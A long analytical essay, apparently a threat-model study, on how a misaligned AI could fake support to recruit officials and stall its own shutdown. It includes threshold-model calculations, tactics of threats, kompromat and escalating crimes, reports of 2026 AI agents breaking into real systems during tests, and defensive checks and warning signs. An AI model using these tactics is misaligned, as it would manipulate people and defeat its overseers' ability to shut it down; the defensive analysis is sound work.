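Capozza finds that a reputation for savagery helps plotters only up to a point. An officer who expects the new junta to punish everyone who stayed out has more reason to join. But purges also harm the junta, and if people fear it enough, it is not worth joining. Extreme terror removes the risk of a coup by making the state worthless to anyone who might seize it. A ruler can get protection without making the state worthless by using terror selectively, whereas indiscriminate terror topples regimes. One likely reason is that officers who are all in danger have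 a common interest in acting.

Research on repression suggests another danger in relying on fear. The World (2022) quotes work by Davenport and others, who argue that overreacting to dissent helps prevent coups but can cause enough moral outrage to start a revolution. An AI might similarly frighten a few ministers into silence, then face an angry public when one of its threats leaked. It would do better to threaten only the people whose help it needed most, though they too could prove the threat by showing someone the message.

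If Capozza is right about where influence comes from, a few real insiders would be much more useful to an AI than a phantom crowd. An engineer who can enter the server room has proximity and the operations chief has command, while a hundred thousand invented followers have neither. The AI would therefore want to fake the chief's support rather than the public's. That lie could do more to persuade the engineer, but the engineer could check it by asking the chief in person.

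Numbers probably do contribute something. In Turkey in 2016, thousands of unarmed people kept tanks inside a base, although the crowd was defending the government. A crowd can also change what insiders think other insiders will do, as it may have done in Moscow. So a fake crowd could have some indirect effect, especially on people who can't easily talk to their colleagues. But once the AI has won over the few people who can stall a shutdown, it no longer needs a crowd to stall it.

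### Loyalty after exposure

Once the bluff is exposed, many recruits lose their reason for joining, but they can't undo what they have done since. Suppose the deputy minister has hidden three shutdown orders and then learns, along with everyone else, that the AI invented its allies. Staying with the AI is now worth 2 if it wins anyway and −4 if it loses. Leaving means confessing, which is worth −2. If q is the chance that the AI still wins, the minister stays when 2q − 4(1 − q) > −2, or q > 1/3.

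If prosecutors punish people who confess almost as harshly as people they catch, with a penalty of 3.5 for confessing, the minister stays when q is above about 8 per cent. With a full amnesty, q would have to be above 67 per cent. Whether recruits stay may therefore depend as much on how the government treats them as on what they now think of the AI.

Recruits who have committed crimes for the AI are likely to find it hardest to leave. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* notes that failed plotters risk prison, exile or death, and that their families sometimes suffer too. Recruits who see no safe way back may go on helping an AI they have come to hate. The AI could also keep a record of every message and threaten to publish it. Even without a threat, recruits would have a reason to keep the police away, since officers who seized the servers might find those records.

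Money is a weaker tie, at least in theory. A fund manager who gave the AI $1 million has lost it whether or not they stay, so the loss should not affect what they do next. But a manager who lent the money and will be repaid only if the AI survives has a reason to help it. Some people would also keep defending a bad investment to avoid admitting their mistake.

Gains that recruits have already received give them a reason to stay only if they would lose those gains by leaving. A company might have earned large profits from software that the AI wrote. If the software still works, those profits don't disappear when the company learns that the AI lied about its allies, and the company may quietly keep dealing with it. An AI that had done useful work for its recruits would therefore be safer after exposure than one that had only made promises, though it would also have depended less on the bluff.

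European history suggests that rewards hold allies better than threats do. Schweller argues that an unwilling ally will desert at the first chance. Napoleon took a third of Prussia's territory in 1807, and in 1813 Prussia joined the coalition that defeated him. He offered Russia territory instead, and Tsar Alexander passed up a chance to restrain him during his 1809 war with Austria. But Russia also joined the 1813 coalition, after Napoleon had attacked his own allies. These states were reacting partly to how Napoleon had treated them, whereas an AI's recruits would be reacting to a lie, and some might be angry enough to expose it even if that meant going to prison themselves.

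An amnesty would make leaving easier, and one limited to the first few people who came forward would give every recruit a reason to hurry. The fear of being late, which leads undecided people to join a coup in Capozza's model, would then lead recruits to leave the AI's coalition. The government would have to be careful about promising an amnesty in advance, because that would also make joining less risky. If the promise lowered the penalty for failure, k, from 3 to 1 while b stayed at 1, the cutoff b/(b + k) would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and people would join against a stronger existing order than before.

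A competing company might also offer the engineer a job, and a government could pay for evidence as well as grant immunity. A recruit can take such an agreement to a lawyer and, if necessary, to court. After the bluff was exposed, recruits would be comparing these offers with promises from an AI they knew had lied.

The easiest favours to obtain also commit people least to the AI. A minister who only asked for another legal opinion can still sign the shutdown order the next morning, while an engineer who secretly copied the AI to servers abroad has done something harder to undo. The AI would therefore want to lead its recruits from small favours to serious crimes before anyone exposed it, but each larger request would give them another chance to refuse and a stronger reason to check its story.

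## The race between recruitment and exposure

In the game of regime change, everyone decides at once, so nobody can check anything between decisions. Premise 4 concerns a slower process, in which the fund manager may wait for the deputy minister to join, and the operations chief may wait for both. Meanwhile, someone may find out that the AI invented its allies. The bluff works only if real support passes the tipping point before that happens.

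### Granovetter's threshold model

The usual model of people joining one after another comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the share of the group they must see join before they will join too. In a riot, someone with a threshold of zero will break a window alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 per cent waits until four in five people are rioting.

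Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 in which one person will riot without seeing anyone else do so, one needs to see one rioter first, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone who needs to see two rioters replaces the person who needs to see one, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows, although the two crowds are almost identical.

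A false belief in one extra rioter would set off the second crowd. If people think two others are rioting when only one is, the two people who need to see two rioters join, which makes three real ones. The person who needs to see three then joins, and everyone else follows in turn, so the false belief has to last for only one round.

If r is the share of people who have joined, the share who will have joined by the next round is F(r), the share whose thresholds are r or lower. Support stops changing when F(r) equals r. At a tipping point this balance is unstable, so support slightly above that point keeps growing and support slightly below it shrinks.

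Granovetter assumed that everyone knows how many others have joined. Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, briefly considered what happens when people don't know. In a market where people buy a product because others have bought it, "confusion about how many other buyers there were" could push sales past a tipping point, after which they would rise to a much higher level. A company could get the same result by cutting its price briefly, and could then restore the old price without losing its new customers. Phantom support would work for an AI as the price cut does for the company, except that the AI would not choose when it ended.

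### A worked example

Nobody has measured people's thresholds for joining an AI, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 40 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so about two thirds of people have thresholds between 25 and 55 per cent. In each round, the AI announces its real supporters plus some phantoms, and everyone believes the total. If real supporters make up a share r of the population and phantoms add a share p, real support in the next round is F(r + p), the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r + p.

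Without phantoms, real support stays below 1 per cent because almost nobody is willing to go first. Above a tipping point of about 34 per cent, nearly everyone eventually joins.

A phantom share of 10 per cent is too small to keep recruitment going. Real support reaches 2 per cent in the first round and 3 per cent in the second, then levels off near 4 per cent.

With a phantom share of 20 per cent, real support rises to 9, 23 and then 59 per cent over three rounds. In a group of forty, eight invented allies would attract about four real ones in the first round, and the real total would then rise to nine and twenty-four. If someone exposes the AI after the second round, people see only the real 23 per cent, which is below the tipping point, so support falls to 13 per cent in the next round and 4 per cent in the one after. Exposure after the third round is too late, because 59 per cent is enough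 to bring in almost everyone else.

The smallest phantom share that works is about 11 per cent, and a share only slightly larger works very slowly. With a phantom share of 12 per cent, real support is only 15 per cent after nine rounds. It passes the tipping point in the twelfth round, when it jumps from 29 to 53 per cent.

Partial exposure may not stop the bluff. Suppose someone proves after the second round that four of the eight phantom allies do not exist, and people keep believing in the other four. Real support still rises from 23 to 33 per cent, then to 58 per cent. The same discovery after the first round would leave real support stuck near 4 per cent. But people who learned that half the list was false would probably stop trusting the rest.

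### Bigger lies are faster and riskier

Suppose each round carries a 20 per cent chance that someone exposes the AI before that round's recruits join. The bluff with 20 per cent phantoms needs three rounds, so it succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of the time. The bluff with 12 per cent phantoms needs twelve rounds, so it succeeds only about 7 per cent of the time.

A larger lie is usually easier to catch. If every lie carried the same risk, an AI would do best to tell the biggest one it could. If each phantom ally could separately give the AI away, doubling the number of phantoms would roughly double the risk. If people instead caught the AI because two of its forged stories contradicted each other, the risk would rise with the square of the phantom share, since doubling the number of phantoms gives about four times as many pairs of stories.

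The table compares these possibilities. In all three, the risk is 20 per cent a round when the phantom share is 20 per cent.

| Phantom share | Rounds needed | Chance of success if the risk never changes | Chance if the risk doubles when the lie doubles | Chance if the risk quadruples when the lie doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 | 7% | 22% | 41% |
| 15% | 5 | 33% | 44% | 55% |
| 20% | 3 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
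| 25% | 2 | 64% | 56% | 47% |
| 35% | 1 | 80% | 65% | 39% |

When the risk only doubles with the size of the lie, big lies still work best because the AI is exposed to that risk for much less time. When the risk quadruples, a medium-sized lie works best, though not by much. An AI would have trouble knowing in advance which of these cases was closest to its own.

All these chances are probably too high, because they depend on people believing any number the AI gives them. A claim that fourteen of forty colleagues have joined is harder to believe than a claim that five have.

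### The assumptions that matter most

Raising the average threshold by 10 points cancels out 10 points of phantom support, so if the average were 50 per cent instead of 40, the bluff with 20 per cent phantoms would stall near 4 per cent.

The bluff's chance of success also depends on how widely the officials' thresholds vary. If the standard deviation were 10 points instead of 15, the same bluff would need eight rounds instead of three, because fewer people would have thresholds low enough to join early. At a 20 per cent risk of exposure per round, its chance of success would fall from 51 to 17 per cent. Granovetter found an even sharper effect in a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25. As the standard deviation grew, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. An AI could not estimate forty officials' thresholds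 accurately enough to know whether their standard deviation was above or below such a jump.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that nearly everyone would join if enough others did. Some people would presumably refuse to help an AI whatever their colleagues did. If these people make up more than about 35 per cent of the group and the others' thresholds stay the same, there is no tipping point. Phantom support could still attract most of the others, but their support would collapse after exposure, even if exposure took years. So premise 4 depends heavily on premise 3. An AI could try to choose a group with few such refusers, but it can't choose who sits on a company's board or signs a shutdown order.

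*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) starts with a block of committed supporters who act regardless of what others do. In one case, where most thresholds are moderate, a block of one ninth of the group brings total support to a quarter. With a slightly larger block, support spreads to everyone. If the supporters in that block were fake, they could still start the movement, but exposure would remove them, and the movement would then keep growing only if more than half of the real people had already joined.

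In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, recruits never leave. If the same were true in the worked example, exposure after the second round would stop recruitment at 23 per cent, but the AI would keep its nine recruits out of forty. Those nine might be enough to stall a shutdown order, though far too few to win over the whole group. But the lie might also make people angry enough to raise their thresholds. If everyone's threshold rose by 20 points, the tipping point would move from 34 to 66 per cent, and the 59 per cent who had joined by the third round would fall short of it.

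Luck also matters in a group of forty. If members' thresholds are random draws from the normal distribution, eight phantoms attract about four people in the first round on average, but two or fewer about 28 per cent of the time. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that, for sudden jumps like this one, the range in which luck decides the outcome shrinks only with the square root of the group's size, so it would be roughly ten times as wide for forty people as for four thousand. A fake might therefore work even if it should be too small, or fail even if it should be large enough.

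Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome more predictable. One likely reason is that someone who acts out of character can fill a gap in the chain, as the phantom rioter did.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* also considers friendship. Suppose a man will join a riot once 50 per cent of the crowd has joined. If 48 of 100 people have joined, he would normally hold back. But if 15 of the 20 people he knows in the crowd have joined, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, he sees the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. An AI would therefore gain more by faking the support of a target's friends than that of strangers, although the target can also most easily ask friends whether they really support it.

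Some people might help an AI only while it looked weak. Granovetter and Soong model this kind of behaviour by adding a second, higher threshold at which people drop out. If 45 per cent of men wear narrow ties, 60 per cent may find them common enough to buy, but 25 per cent of men may already find them too common, so only 35 per cent buy them next. Similarly, an official might do a small favour for an AI that seemed harmless, then report it when it seemed about to take over. If so, an AI that exaggerated its support would lose some of its existing helpers.

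Real movements also often recruit only part of a group. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) criticises the usual bell-shaped distribution of thresholds because it tends to predict that either nobody or everybody eventually acts. The paper derives a broader distribution from networks in which people respond to their neighbours, and this allows a movement to settle at an intermediate size. The sharp difference between exposure after the second round and after the third is therefore partly due to the bell-shaped distribution.

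### How long a round takes

Comparing the model's rounds with the window requires knowing how long a round lasts. Braun (1995), in *Individual Thresholds and Social Diffusion*, applied threshold models to the Monday demonstrations in East Germany, where people could see each week how many others had come. If each round lasted a week, the bluff with 20 per cent phantoms would take three weeks and the one with 12 per cent phantoms would take twelve weeks.

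Suppose the chance of exposure is 2 per cent a day, so half of all bluffs end within about five weeks. A bluff that needs three rounds then succeeds 94 per cent of the time if each round takes a day, 65 per cent if each takes a week, and 16 per cent if each takes a month. If the AI could last as long as the typical fraud in the ACFE survey, which took a year to detect, even a bluff that needed twelve monthly rounds would succeed about half the time.

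The length of a round depends on what the AI wants people to do. An official can delay a signature immediately. Moving money usually takes between a few seconds and a few days, although a bank may question a large payment to a stranger. Hiring someone often takes weeks or months. Gaining public office may mean waiting years for an election, and a new data centre can easily take more than a year to build. These are rough estimates, but they differ so much that more exact ones would hardly change the argument.

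An AI with a window of a few weeks therefore cannot build its own power from nothing. It would have to win over people who already hold an office, control a budget or run a data centre, and it would need them to act. A promise counts as support in the threshold model, so the AI could pass the tipping point on promises alone and still be easy to switch off.

A 2026 incident illustrates how much faster an AI can work on computers than it can obtain things from the outside world. During a hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, but all of them failed. It then found an email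 provider that did not require one, published the package and broke into a security company's systems. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the test runs in this and similar incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

### Unauthorised acts that nobody noticed

In 2026, several AI agents took unauthorised actions that nobody discovered for weeks or months. These delays are the closest thing to a measurement of how long a misaligned AI might go unnoticed.

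| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | August | September |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | May | Late July | 18 September |

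OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. It retrieved public and non-public data, although OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later, in a review covering billions of test and training runs.

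OpenAI then took another month to tell the Australian government. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the total delay from breach to notification at 84 days. The government's own systems had not detected anything. An official investigation will look into why, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and within two days found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The first search also missed the January break-in, which Anthropic found in August. To look for others, it scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that seemed most likely to matter.

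In May, Gemini guessed a password to enter one company's system and entered two others using login details it had found online. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Irregular, the company running the test, told the affected AI developers about the problem in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* learned of them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended.

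A developer can therefore know what its AI has done for weeks before anyone else does. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 44 days before the public did. If a developer kept quiet about a bluff for that long to protect its reputation, the bluff could continue, even though the developer didn't want to help the AI.

All these delays come from incidents that were found, so others may have lasted longer. But they also date from a year when developers were only starting to look for such incidents. Anthropic says its new monitors, which can block an agent while it is working, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. A second set of monitors, which reads an agent's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the agent was in a simulation.

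### Why a bluff would surface sooner

An intrusion can succeed without anyone noticing it. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence of the break-ins, which went unnoticed because nobody was looking in the right place. A claim to be winning works only if people hear it, so a bluffing AI would have to write to ministers and fund managers, and to reach more of them in every round.

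Publishing the package on PyPI was the most public act in Anthropic's incidents, but PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 computers had run it. Software can do a lot of harm in an hour, but very few people would change sides that quickly. PyPI's systems scan for malicious code, but no similar filter checks whether a claim about secret allies is true.

The developers' searches would be less useful against an AI that had escaped. OpenAI and Anthropic found the break-ins by searching their own records of their agents' actions. If an AI were running on rented servers, its developer would have no such records, so exposure would depend more on the people who received its messages and the companies whose services it used.

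The AI could slow the spread of awkward questions by approaching a few people at a time and asking them to keep quiet. But that would also slow recruitment, because the people it approached could not see others join and would have to rely on what the AI told them.

Even if somebody reported the AI on the first day, exposure might take much longer. OpenAI sent its warning about Medicare to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's security team didn't look at it for almost 36 hours. The team confirmed the weakness five days after the email arrived. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and the government took two weeks to tell the public. This warning came from the company that had built the agent, and it included an offer of supporting evidence. A fund manager who forwarded a strange letter might wait longer for an answer.

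If each round of recruitment took three days, those nine days would be just enough for the bluff with 20 per cent phantoms to pass its tipping point. With weekly rounds, the AI would have only 9 per cent real support by then, and exposure would easily end the bluff. Such a public bluff seems more likely to go undetected for days or a few weeks than for the months that the 2026 break-ins stayed hidden. That could be long enough to get a shutdown order delayed or some money transferred, but probably not to hire a workforce, win an office or build a data centre.

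## Checks that would end the bluff early, and its warning signs

A warning that reaches the right person may still change nothing, because people can join the side they expect to win even when they doubt its claims. Each of the AI's contacts may expect the others to join anyway, like the ten generals who separately discovered the forged list, so the bluff can succeed even if nobody believes the AI.

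### Private warnings and public ones

Warning people one at a time helps less than we might expect. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who may confirm a piece of news to each other many times and still fail to act on it together. The version below takes its odds and payoffs from *Rubinstein's Proof* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Suppose the colonel and the deputy minister can stop the AI if they act together. There is a 51 per cent chance that the AI is strong, in which case each of them gains 2 by holding back and loses 4 by acting. Otherwise it is bluffing, and each gains 2 if they act together, loses 4 by acting alone, and gains nothing by holding back. Only the colonel finds out which is true. If the AI is bluffing, the colonel's computer automatically e-mails the minister's, which confirms receipt, and the computers keep confirming each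 other's confirmations until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of failing.

A minister who hears nothing is about 99 per cent sure that the AI is strong, and holds back. A colonel who knows that the AI is bluffing but gets no reply can't tell whether the e-mail or the reply failed. The e-mail is slightly more likely to have failed (50.3 per cent), because a reply can fail only if the e-mail arrived. If the e-mail failed, the minister will hold back, so the colonel would lose about 1 on average by acting, even if a minister who got the e-mail would act. The colonel therefore holds back too. The same reasoning applies to a minister who got the e-mail but no answer to the confirmation, and to each later confirmation, so neither of them acts even after twenty confirmations.

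Real people rarely reason through so many steps. In one of two studies in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants watched videos of two security guards who saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or each from a hiding place. When the guards were in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants thought they had reason to believe a statement with 18 layers of "he knows that she knows", compared with 17.5 per cent when the guards watched from hiding. People seem to treat a public event as common knowledge without working through the layers. The 17.5 per cent result also suggests that a private warning would lead a few people to assume, wrongly, that everyone else had heard it too.

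Those participants only judged what other people could know. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), participants decided whether to risk cooperating with a partner. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners or when each had found out separately.

A third party can also solve the coordination problem in the e-mail game by telling everyone at once. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can then act together if messages fail rarely enough. With the payoffs above, suppose a security agency e-mails both officials and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing. An official who receives the warning is 99 per cent sure that the other has it too. If each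 expects the other to act on it, the average payoff from acting is 1.94. Acting stays worthwhile until about a third of the messages fail.

The agency would probably have to address all forty together. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's problem can persist when more than two players meet publicly in groups but never all at once, so briefing each ministry separately might not be enough. Perfect certainty isn't necessary, though. *Beyond unison*, a paper about making music together, cites formal work showing that people behave much as they would with common knowledge if they are all nearly sure of a fact, nearly sure that the others are nearly sure, and so on.

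The announcement also has to come before real support passes the tipping point, and from someone each of the forty expects the others to believe. If half of them distrust the source, each has to guess whether the others believed the news.

### When a true exposure looks fake

A liar's obvious reply to being exposed is to call the evidence a forgery, and researchers call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, followed by made-up responses from the politicians. When the report was in text, falsely calling it misinformation won politicians more support than staying silent or apologising, but the tactic was largely ineffective against video.

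Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake did help a politician. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech, then a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. Participants rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7 after the false claim and 3.0 after the apology.

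The two results conflict less than they seem to. Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology, which admits the offence, while the video experiments by Schiff and colleagues compared it with silence. In the analysis by Grohmann and colleagues, only about a sixth of the difference came from people thinking that someone had manipulated the clip. Much of the rest may reflect how badly people react to an apology. This suggests that a bluffing AI could dismiss an auditor's written report more easily than a recording of a supposed ally denying everything, though it could try to dismiss the recording too.

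Denying true evidence about who is in charge can have serious effects. Schiff and colleagues mention a video that showed Gabon's president in good health. A claim that the video was a deepfake helped bring about a failed military coup.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had trouble convincing people that he was alive. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. He gave a televised briefing on 12 March, and people claimed to see six fingers on one hand. Three days later he posted a video from a café, holding up both hands, and people said the coffee should have spilled. The fact-checking site BOOM reports that the chatbot Grok also called genuine footage fake, and describes a loop in which people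 grew less convinced as more evidence appeared.

Detection software gave inconclusive results. One detection company found no sign of AI in the café video, while two university researchers got mixed results from his videos. Better evidence came from people independent of his office. The café published its own pictures of the visit, and on 17 March the American ambassador appeared beside him. Meanwhile, a forger had circulated a fake statement from the prime minister's office calling his condition unconfirmed. An AI could presumably also forge an official statement exposing a bluff, or one retracting such a statement.

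The number of posts does not show how many people believed the rumour about Netanyahu, and the officials who mattered most could meet him in person. A bluffing AI would also be trying to convince insiders, who can often verify a claim face to face. But few journalists would spend a week checking whether a deputy minister had really denied something. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026), called verifying everything "incredibly exhausting" and said that not everyone had the means to do it.

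A ministry could reduce the danger by telling its staff in advance where they will hear about any AI incident. If everyone knows that a named official will announce it in person at an all-staff meeting, a forged e-mail is less likely to pass for the announcement.

### Checks on an AI's claims

The table lists checks that could expose an AI's claim to be winning. The times are rough estimates.

| Check | What it could expose | Time needed | Availability in 2026 |
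|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting alleged allies through a separate channel | Invented allies | Minutes to days | Open to anyone who can reach them |
| Proof of personhood | Crowds of invented accounts | Seconds, once people have enrolled | Partial |
| Signatures and content provenance | Forged letters and recordings | Seconds, if genuine senders use them | Partial |
| Records of computing power and money | Rented, borrowed or invented resources | Minutes to weeks | The records exist, but outsiders can rarely see them |
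| A test the doubter sets | Powers or allies the AI lacks | Hours to days | Open to anyone, with no standard procedure |
| Incident disclosure by developers | An escaped agent and what it really has | Days to months | Partial |
| A safe way back for recruits | The AI's messages, servers and real allies | Unpredictable | Established for cartels, apparently not for an AI's helpers |

Contacts can check the AI's claims through channels it doesn't control. Phoning an alleged ally is an ordinary precaution, but visiting in person is safer if the AI can imitate voices or has broken into the ministry's telephone system. Gathering all forty contacts in one room would also weaken the AI's excuse that an ally who denies involvement is keeping a secret. A real recruit could still lie, but everyone there would see a roomful of people publicly refuse the AI, and a recruit who had joined in that refusal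 would find it awkward to help the AI openly later.

A platform might ask users for **proof of personhood**, meaning evidence that a real person is behind each account. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger identity signals of this sort, but warn that millions of internet users have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that intruders can take over verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may also need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously, rechecking them from time to time, and charging a token fee that would add up for anyone running thousands of accounts. These measures wouldn't catch real people who post what an AI writes for them.

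**Provenance.** A cryptographic signature can show within seconds that a letter came from a ministry's own system and that nobody has altered it. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches similar records to photographs and videos. A missing signature is useful evidence only if genuine senders nearly always sign. If 95 in 100 genuine letters are signed, forgeries are 20 times as likely as genuine letters to lack a signature, but if only one in ten is signed, an unsigned letter is hardly suspicious. The European Union's AI Act requires AI providers to mark synthetic content, but an AI running its own copy on rented servers would have no reason to comply.

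**Computing power and money.** A cloud company knows what each customer rents, and a bank has to identify its account holders, but neither will normally tell a stranger. Police can get these records more easily than a fund manager can, though it may take weeks. Control of a bitcoin address is easier to check, because an AI can prove it within minutes by signing a phrase the manager chooses. The manager can then see every payment in and out of the address. Two recruits who compared addresses might find that the AI had shown them both the same $100,000. But the signature would not show who else had a claim on the money.

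A test that the fund manager chooses can check for allies without asking them to confess. Suppose the AI claims twelve allies in a ministry, but only four are real. The manager draws three of the names by lot and asks for each person to quote a particular line of poetry at tomorrow's public meeting. The chance that all three are real is below 2 per cent. But the AI might pose as a speechwriter and get a stranger to quote the line, so passing a test this harmless is weaker evidence than it appears. The manager should also tell the police beforehand, since setting tests for a rogue AI can look like negotiating with it.

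**Incident disclosure.** A developer whose agent has escaped may know roughly how weak it is, and the forty contacts need that information. In 2026 developers often took weeks or months to discover or disclose what their agents had done. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If each round took three days, the bluff with 20 per cent phantoms would need less than 15 days. The reports also go to a state emergency agency, so they may not become common knowledge among the people an AI is trying to win over.

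Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would publish verified reports of incidents. It could act as the mediator in the e-mail game if people already trusted it before they needed it. Schroeder and colleagues expect political resistance to such measures, partly because politicians often spread misleading information. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

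**Amnesty for recruits.** Recruits hold the best evidence against the AI, including its messages to them, and immunity could encourage them to hand it over. Competition authorities in the United States and the European Union already grant immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses and meets their conditions. No country seems to have a comparable scheme for people who have helped an AI. Any such scheme would also have to guard against the AI setting up a fake amnesty office and helpline to find out which recruits were wavering, a problem that cartels rarely pose. Recruits would therefore do better to go through a lawyer or report to a police station in person.

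### Signs at each stage

Before the AI approaches anyone powerful, the first sign may be many new voices with a shared origin, such as accounts that opened in the same week and push the same idea in different words. In simulations described in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), coordinated agents shifted a group's beliefs in a chosen direction, and the new beliefs settled quickly. Real groups may change their beliefs more slowly, but investigators could still have little time.

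Detectors catch clumsy campaigns much better than careful ones. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) inserted AI-written campaigns into 1.07 million real messages from 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging service. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out or dropped the links. Comparing the meaning of messages caught loud campaigns, even across languages, but missed quiet ones.

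Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated platforms, since investigators rarely know for certain which real accounts belong to a campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried this, and every detector failed. Their simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaigns did not stand out. Researchers would need simulations with much more varied background messages to measure how well a detector works.

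A small group is also harder to find than a large one. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) calculate how far a group's coordination must exceed chance before any method can reliably detect it. By their formula, a group of 8 among 100,000 accounts would have to give a signal about 2.6 times as strong as a group of 40 would. Combining four independent and equally strong kinds of evidence, such as links, hashtags, replies and reposts, halves the signal required. An AI that needs to bluff only forty people could keep its group of fake accounts small enough to escape detection.

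Honest crowds produce the same patterns. *TeleTwin* reports that about half of the real forwarded messages went out within roughly two hours of the original, and a tenth within about two minutes. On the first day of the Iran–Israel war in June 2025, the channels posted ten times as many messages about the conflict as on a typical day that summer. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) lists viral trends, memes and shared identities as innocent causes of such bursts. In a study of 26 known influence operations, Iannucci and colleagues could almost always find a group of accounts that acted together unusually often, but it was not always the group running the operation.

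When the AI starts approaching people, it may claim that its victory is inevitable instead of giving them reasons to support it. For example, it might send the operations chief a letter saying only that resistance is pointless. Companies selling new technology and election campaigns claiming momentum often make similar appeals, but they usually also say what the product does or what the candidate will change, so a message that offers only inevitability deserves more suspicion.

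Another sign is that the named allies cannot be reached. Ministers are busy, and early investors in an honest company sometimes want to stay anonymous, but an honest company can usually produce at least one person willing to answer questions. Deadlines that prevent checking are also a sign, though a weak one, since honest funding rounds and sales have deadlines too. The fund manager could ask for one more week to make a specific phone call. An honest seller may well agree, but a bluffer has good reason to refuse or change the subject.

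Once support starts arriving, investigators may find money or machines they cannot trace to an owner, but donors who want privacy and firms that hold property through other companies leave similar gaps. The most worrying sign is real officials acting on claims that nobody has verified, because the bluff is then starting to come true. The deputy minister may delay an order because the operations chief has joined, while the chief joined because of the reported delay. Asking each of them who checked the original claim would show that they were relying on each other.

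Ordinary offices also rely on one another's word. An official's behaviour may also have nothing to do with the AI. During the rumours that Netanyahu had died, an aide interrupted a television interview with the American treasury secretary because the president wanted to see him. A post treating the interruption as proof of the death drew 8.3 million views, according to Tuquero. A bluffing AI could likewise claim to have delayed any order that happened to be late.

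### How much a warning sign proves

Most campaigns that show one of these signs will be innocent, because innocent campaigns are much more common. Suppose 1 campaign in 100 is a bluff by an AI, and a sign appears in 80 per cent of the bluffs and 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 campaigns, 8 of the 10 bluffs and 99 of the 990 innocent campaigns would show the sign. Of those 107 campaigns, 8 would be bluffs, or about 7 per cent.

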